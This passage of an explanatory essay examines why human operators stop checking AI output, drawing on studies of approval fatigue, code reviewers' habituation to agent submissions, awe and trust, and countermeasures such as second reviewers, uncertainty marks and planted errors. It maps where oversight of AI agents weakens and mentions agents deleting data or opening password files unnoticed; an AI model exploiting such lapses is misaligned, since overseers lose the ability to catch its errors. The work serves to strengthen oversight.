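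David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry has shaped regulation to suit itself. For example, a large company can afford a department that writes risk assessments, while a small competitor may not. Sacks and critics such as Crawford could agree that grand claims sometimes serve the companies that make them, but Sacks objects to more regulation, while Campolo and Crawford want companies to be held accountable for their systems.

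Sacks has also argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead in AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, who generally preferred safety rules even when the question mentioned that risk.

Also in November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. These warnings exposed the companies to a legal challenge, whether or not it succeeds.

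An experiment could test whether reading those warnings makes voters more likely to support Amodei's plan or the nonprofits' demand for a halt. It could not show whether Sacks's accusation is right, because that depends on what the rules would require and which companies could afford to comply.

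## Operators: awe, experience and the checking of AI output

Operators depend less than the public on other people's descriptions of AI, because they watch a system work every day. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its agent for writing software, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. (An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, such as editing files and running commands.) After a few months, these users know a good deal about what the system gets right. They also have several reasons, unrelated to awe, to stop checking its output.

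### Why people stop checking

One reason operators check less is that the system is usually right. A clerk who has checked 200 invoices and found one mistake has learned, correctly, that most of her checks find nothing. Checking also takes time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions from Copilot, an AI coding assistant. It also cites evidence that people monitor automation less closely when busy with other tasks, and that they pay less attention to warnings as they are repeated.

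*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make this worse by giving their users several jobs at once. Someone who asks an agent to reorganise a customer database has to pursue her own goal, approve each step, judge whether the step is right and imagine what it might break. The agent works faster than she can read, so she may start approving requests just to keep it moving, which is usually called "approval fatigue".

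Fluent writing also hides mistakes. A language model writes its wrong answers in the same confident prose as its right ones, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that users tend to mistake polished writing for reliability. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, though a citation is weak evidence until someone checks it.

A tired operator and an awed one can look identical, since both click "approve". One way to tell them apart would be to give each an extra hour and remind them of the consequences of a mistake. The tired operator would probably start checking again, but the awed one may see no point because she thinks the system is beyond her judgement.

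### Advice that costs people money

*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) tested whether people follow AI advice to their own detriment. The study used a game the team had described in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023). One player either keeps a sum of money or hands all of it to a partner. If she hands it over, the experimenters triple it, and the partner then either keeps everything or returns half.

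If a player starts with 10 coins and hands them over, they become 30, and she gets back either 15 or nothing. If she cares only about money, she should hand them over only when she thinks the chance of a return is above 10/15, or about 67%. Partners change every round. In one round, she also receives a recommendation based on the new partner's past decisions, and learns that it came from either an expert or a language model.

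Klingbeil and colleagues found that people over-relied on advice merely because they knew it came from an AI. They followed it even when it contradicted both their own assessment and the information in front of them. This often cost them money and sometimes hurt others. For example, a player who wrongly keeps her 10 coins deprives a trustworthy partner of a share of 30.

Players received advice only once, so neither past experience of the adviser being right nor fatigue from approving many outputs can explain the result. That leaves the reputation of AI, through which awe might also influence people. But the experiment was not about awe, and players may just have believed that software is good at predicting behaviour.

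Other experiments have not found this effect. In *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, Voorter (2026) ran a simplified version of the game with 71 people, nearly all aged 18 to 24. They followed advice about 41–42% of the time whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or another participant, and time pressure made no difference. Voorter had calculated that the study needed at least 104 people, so it could have missed a modest effect.

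Students' familiarity with ChatGPT by 2026 may partly explain why its name didn't impress them, but it can't be the whole explanation, because *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) also found no significant effect when the chatbot was new. In that experiment, 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions with advice from a language model, and they gave the advice about the same weight whether it was labelled as coming from an "AI chatbot" or an "expert". They also did not give significantly more weight to right advice than to wrong advice, which is a more serious problem for oversight.

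Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concludes that how much people rely on AI depends on the situation, with no general tendency to defer to it or distrust it. An experiment on a one-off game may therefore be a poor guide to how much a claims handler relies on AI in their thousandth case.

### Developers who supervise coding agents

Software development offers better evidence about long experience, because review systems record who approved what. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over seven months of 2025 as they wrote 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The table compares the tenth of these reviews whose writers had the least experience at the time with the tenth whose writers had the most.

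| Measure | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The latest tenth may contain more reviews from people who review a lot. Comparing the first and second halves of each reviewer's own record is safer, and shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The rise followed reviewers' experience more closely than the date, and the typical submission didn't get smaller. Approvals of human-written code fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

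Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which is part of the reason Yu and colleagues think reviewers were inspecting the code less closely. But better code would produce the same pattern, because people who find nothing wrong have little to comment on. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents received updates during 2025. Counting the bugs later found in approved code would help show whether reviewers had become careless.

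Either way, awe is unlikely to explain the rise in approvals. If awe made reviewers approve more and faded with use, approvals should have been highest at the start and then fallen.

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent's actions can do harm that the finished code doesn't show, such as deleting data or opening a file of passwords. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Careless approval may have caused some of those incidents, but knowing about the danger evidently doesn't guarantee caution.

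Experienced users may also be supervising differently rather than less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for newer users. Similarly, a manager who stops reading every email an assistant sends can still keep control if she notices when something is wrong and steps in. Usage records can't show the errors that nobody noticed.

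*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes oversight as improvised habits that start when developers configure and plan the work. Mitchell and colleagues mention two common shortcuts, assuming that an agent will follow its plan and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both save time, and developers can take them whatever they feel about the agent.

### Emotions and an x-ray aid

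The most direct test of emotion is Shirase's (2026) University of Missouri–St. Louis dissertation, *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, which studied how happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear affect people who screen x-rays with an automated aid. Shirase succeeded in producing some of these emotions, but found no significant relationship between emotion and either trust in the aid or reliance on it. People's general propensity to trust strongly predicted how much they trusted the aid at first.

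Shirase also studied whether emotion changed how people coped with the aid's errors. The dissertation's abstract gives no separate result on this, so we can learn little from it about whether emotional operators recover from a visible mistake faster or slower than calm ones.

Awe was not among the five emotions. The closest were interest and fear, and fear is part of threat-based awe. The emotions were also unrelated to the aid, so an operator who fears the aid itself may behave differently.

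Shirase's adviser, Stephanie Merritt, had earlier found that emotion did matter. In *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions* (2011), Merritt showed people videos that put them in a good or bad mood before a similar x-ray task. Happier people trusted and liked the system more throughout. Early in the task, only liking significantly predicted how much people relied on the system; later, trust did. People's estimates of the system's accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point.

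*Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors* describes an x-ray task in which people got advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Among those who used the advice, people who liked the aid better than the person came to rely on it more during the first half of the task, but liking made no significant difference in the second half. If awe works like liking, it should matter most in an operator's first days with a system. But Shirase's result casts doubt on whether emotion has a dependable effect even in that period.

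Feelings about the system itself may matter more. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), a study of automated driving, found that anxious and hostile feelings were associated with lower trust. The car's performance also predicted trust, but people's earlier beliefs about how risky such cars are did not. This fits the idea that people come to judge a system by their experience of it instead of its reputation, at least when they can see how well it is performing.

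### A short feeling with a long effect

One argument for ignoring awe is that it shouldn't last. A daily user, like the translator who has worked with the same system for two years, comes to expect what once astonished her. Tully and colleagues found that people who know more about AI feel less awe of it, although knowledge isn't the same as daily use. Nobody seems to have measured how awe of an AI system changes over months of work with it.

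Even if awe fades within a week, it could leave a habit behind. Suppose an operator starts with no idea how often a system makes mistakes and treats every error rate as equally likely. After she has checked n outputs and found no errors, she should put the chance that the next one is wrong at

1 / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. She keeps checking while that chance is greater than the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed error. Now suppose that an awe-inspiring demonstration leads her to start as if she had already seen 20 correct outputs. Her estimate becomes 1 / (n + 22), which is lower at first but almost the same after a few hundred checks. Here is what happens if the system is really wrong 5% of the time:

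| Cost of a missed error | Starting point | Checks before she stops, if she finds no error | Chance that these checks reveal an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the cost of a check | No awe | 8 | 34% |
| 10 times the cost of a check | Awe | 0 | 0% |
| 100 times the cost of a check | No awe | 98 | 99% |
| 100 times the cost of a check | Awe | 78 | 98% |

Awe hardly matters when mistakes are serious, because the operator checks enough outputs to find out what the system is like. When mistakes are minor, an operator who is in awe of the system never starts checking. She therefore can't discover that she was wrong about it, and its record still looks perfect to her long after the awe has gone. The figures are invented, but they suggest that researchers should watch what operators do in their first week.

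An operator's sense of a system's record can also be wrong for other reasons. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had sped them up when they had taken 19% longer. Newer tools may well save them time, but these programmers misjudged the effect on their own work, which they knew better than anyone.

### New models and work nobody can judge

The opposite argument is that awe keeps coming back, because AI companies release better models every few months and each may do something operators had thought impossible. If this recurring awe made people more deferential, they would give agents noticeably more freedom after each release.

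In Anthropic's usage data, the longest stretches of work that Claude Code did without stopping grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, and the increase was smooth across model releases. The Decoder reports that growing trust among experienced users, more ambitious tasks and steady product improvements may have contributed.

This is only weak evidence against returning awe. The figures cover the very longest stretches, while a typical one lasts about 45 seconds. They also combine many users, who may feel awe on different days and about different tasks, so sudden changes in individuals average out into a smooth line.

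Awe that returns would matter most where the operator can't judge the work. A building inspector supervising a system that checks drawings for missing fire exits can look for the exits herself. But if the system starts predicting how smoke will spread through a tower, using methods she never learned, its past success with exits is little evidence that its predictions are right, and she may have only its reputation to go on. In an article for CREST, a British centre for security research, Ella Glikson argues that emotion affects trust more when people find a system's reliability hard to evaluate, and that this can lead to over-trust.

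In an experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell who was lying, with help from AI advisers of different quality. When they relied on a poor adviser without knowing it was poor, they did worse than they would have done alone, partly because they expected too much of AI. Their performance recovered once the researchers revealed the adviser's real accuracy.

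People in this experiment stopped over-relying once they had one relevant fact. Awe is not the same as high expectations, but if it works by raising them, publishing a system's accuracy on the operator's own kind of case might undo much of the over-reliance. This is harder for a new model on a new task, because nobody has measured its accuracy yet.

### After a visible error

A glaring mistake might end both awe and deference, but the evidence on deference is mixed. Irlenbusch cites a well-known 2015 study in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make errors. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, found that people can lose trust in a system and still use its advice as before.

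Their 131 participants sorted images, first alone and then, in a second session, with advice they thought came from an AI. Some sorted geometric shapes, and others judged whether pictures were real photographs. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and then returned to 90%. People noticed the decline, and their trust fell slightly. Trust did not return to its original level when the advice improved, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an article from TRR 318, the research centre where Peters and Scharlau work.

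Participants' sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well they sorted the images, was 2.0 before the phase in which the advice was often wrong, 1.3 or 1.4 during it, and 2.0 afterwards. They went back to following the advice, which was sensible because it was mostly right again, but seeing so many errors hadn't made them any better at the task than before. An operator could similarly lose her awe of a system after an absurd mistake, say so in a survey, and check its work no more than she used to.

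Some participants in the experiment were told only that the system was good but imperfect, while others were also warned to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The warning didn't help. It slightly reduced the gain in sensitivity from right advice, from 1.5 to 1.4, and barely reduced the loss from wrong advice, from 0.68 to 0.64.

Orchinik and Rand's warning about chatbots worked better, perhaps because it was more specific. Timing may matter too. Peters and Scharlau mention another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout did reduce over-reliance. But such a disclaimer may become less effective over time if people pay less attention to repeated warnings.

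### Measures that prompt checking

If feelings and warnings are unreliable, an employer can change the task so that people have to check, for example by making operators decide before they see the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. Schreck and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that designs that force people to think first can reduce over-reliance. However, participants liked the most effective designs least.

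Deciding first doesn't help much if people then handle disagreements badly. Suppose an operator answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI system answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they disagree 26 times, and the AI is right in 18 of those. If the operator switches to the AI's answer at the average rates that Berger and colleagues found (34% when it is right and 20% when it is wrong), she gets 84.5 answers right, fewer than the 90 she would get by always accepting the AI's answer.

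Berger and colleagues favour a different arrangement, in which a second person settles each disagreement.

| Arrangement | Right answers out of 100 | Human judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 80 | 100 |
| AI alone | 90 | 0 |
| Operator decides, sees the AI's answer, may switch | 84.5 | 100, plus 26 second thoughts |
| A second person settles disagreements | 92.8 | 126 |

Here the second person is also right 80% of the time. For every 100 cases, the arrangement gets fewer than three more answers right than the AI alone and takes 126 human judgements, which might be worthwhile for cancer scans but not for film recommendations. The gain would be smaller in practice, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. If the first operator copies the AI's answer, the two never disagree and nobody calls the second person.

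Expressions of uncertainty require less work from the operator, since they direct her to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 100 outputs and marks 20 outputs as doubtful. If 15 of the errors are among those 20, an operator who checks only the marked outputs finds three quarters of the errors for a fifth of the work. If the marks are no better than chance, she finds about four errors and misses 16. Ibrahim and colleagues report that such signals affect over-reliance, but that language models still can't express uncertainty reliably. Even good marks have a drawback, because the operator will probably look less closely at the 80 unmarked outputs.

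Explanations seem to help only with easy decisions, where people need them least. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that showing which features had led to an AI's prediction reduced over-reliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones. If the smoke forecast came with an explanation, the building inspector couldn't check that either.

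Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals, but their study didn't test either measure. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers, and more than half of the answers about what would make them grant agents more autonomy were requests for clear limits, visible actions or a way to undo what the agents had done. A way to undo actions limits the harm from a missed error, though it doesn't make anyone check more carefully.

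Planting errors is the most direct way to find out whether an operator is checking. Airport security software already inserts pictures of fake weapons into x-rays of real bags. A hospital could likewise slip wrong doses into an AI system's recommendations and count how many the pharmacist catches. This would work whether she is awed, bored or overworked, and it would give her a reason to look closely at every dose.

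Evidence on how much planted errors improve the checking of AI output is hard to find, but some of the drawbacks are easy to estimate. If the pharmacist catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78%. Narrowing that range takes many more planted errors, each of which takes up some of her time. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the system's own mistakes, which would make her look more careful than she is. If she misses a planted error, someone has to remove it before a patient gets the dose.
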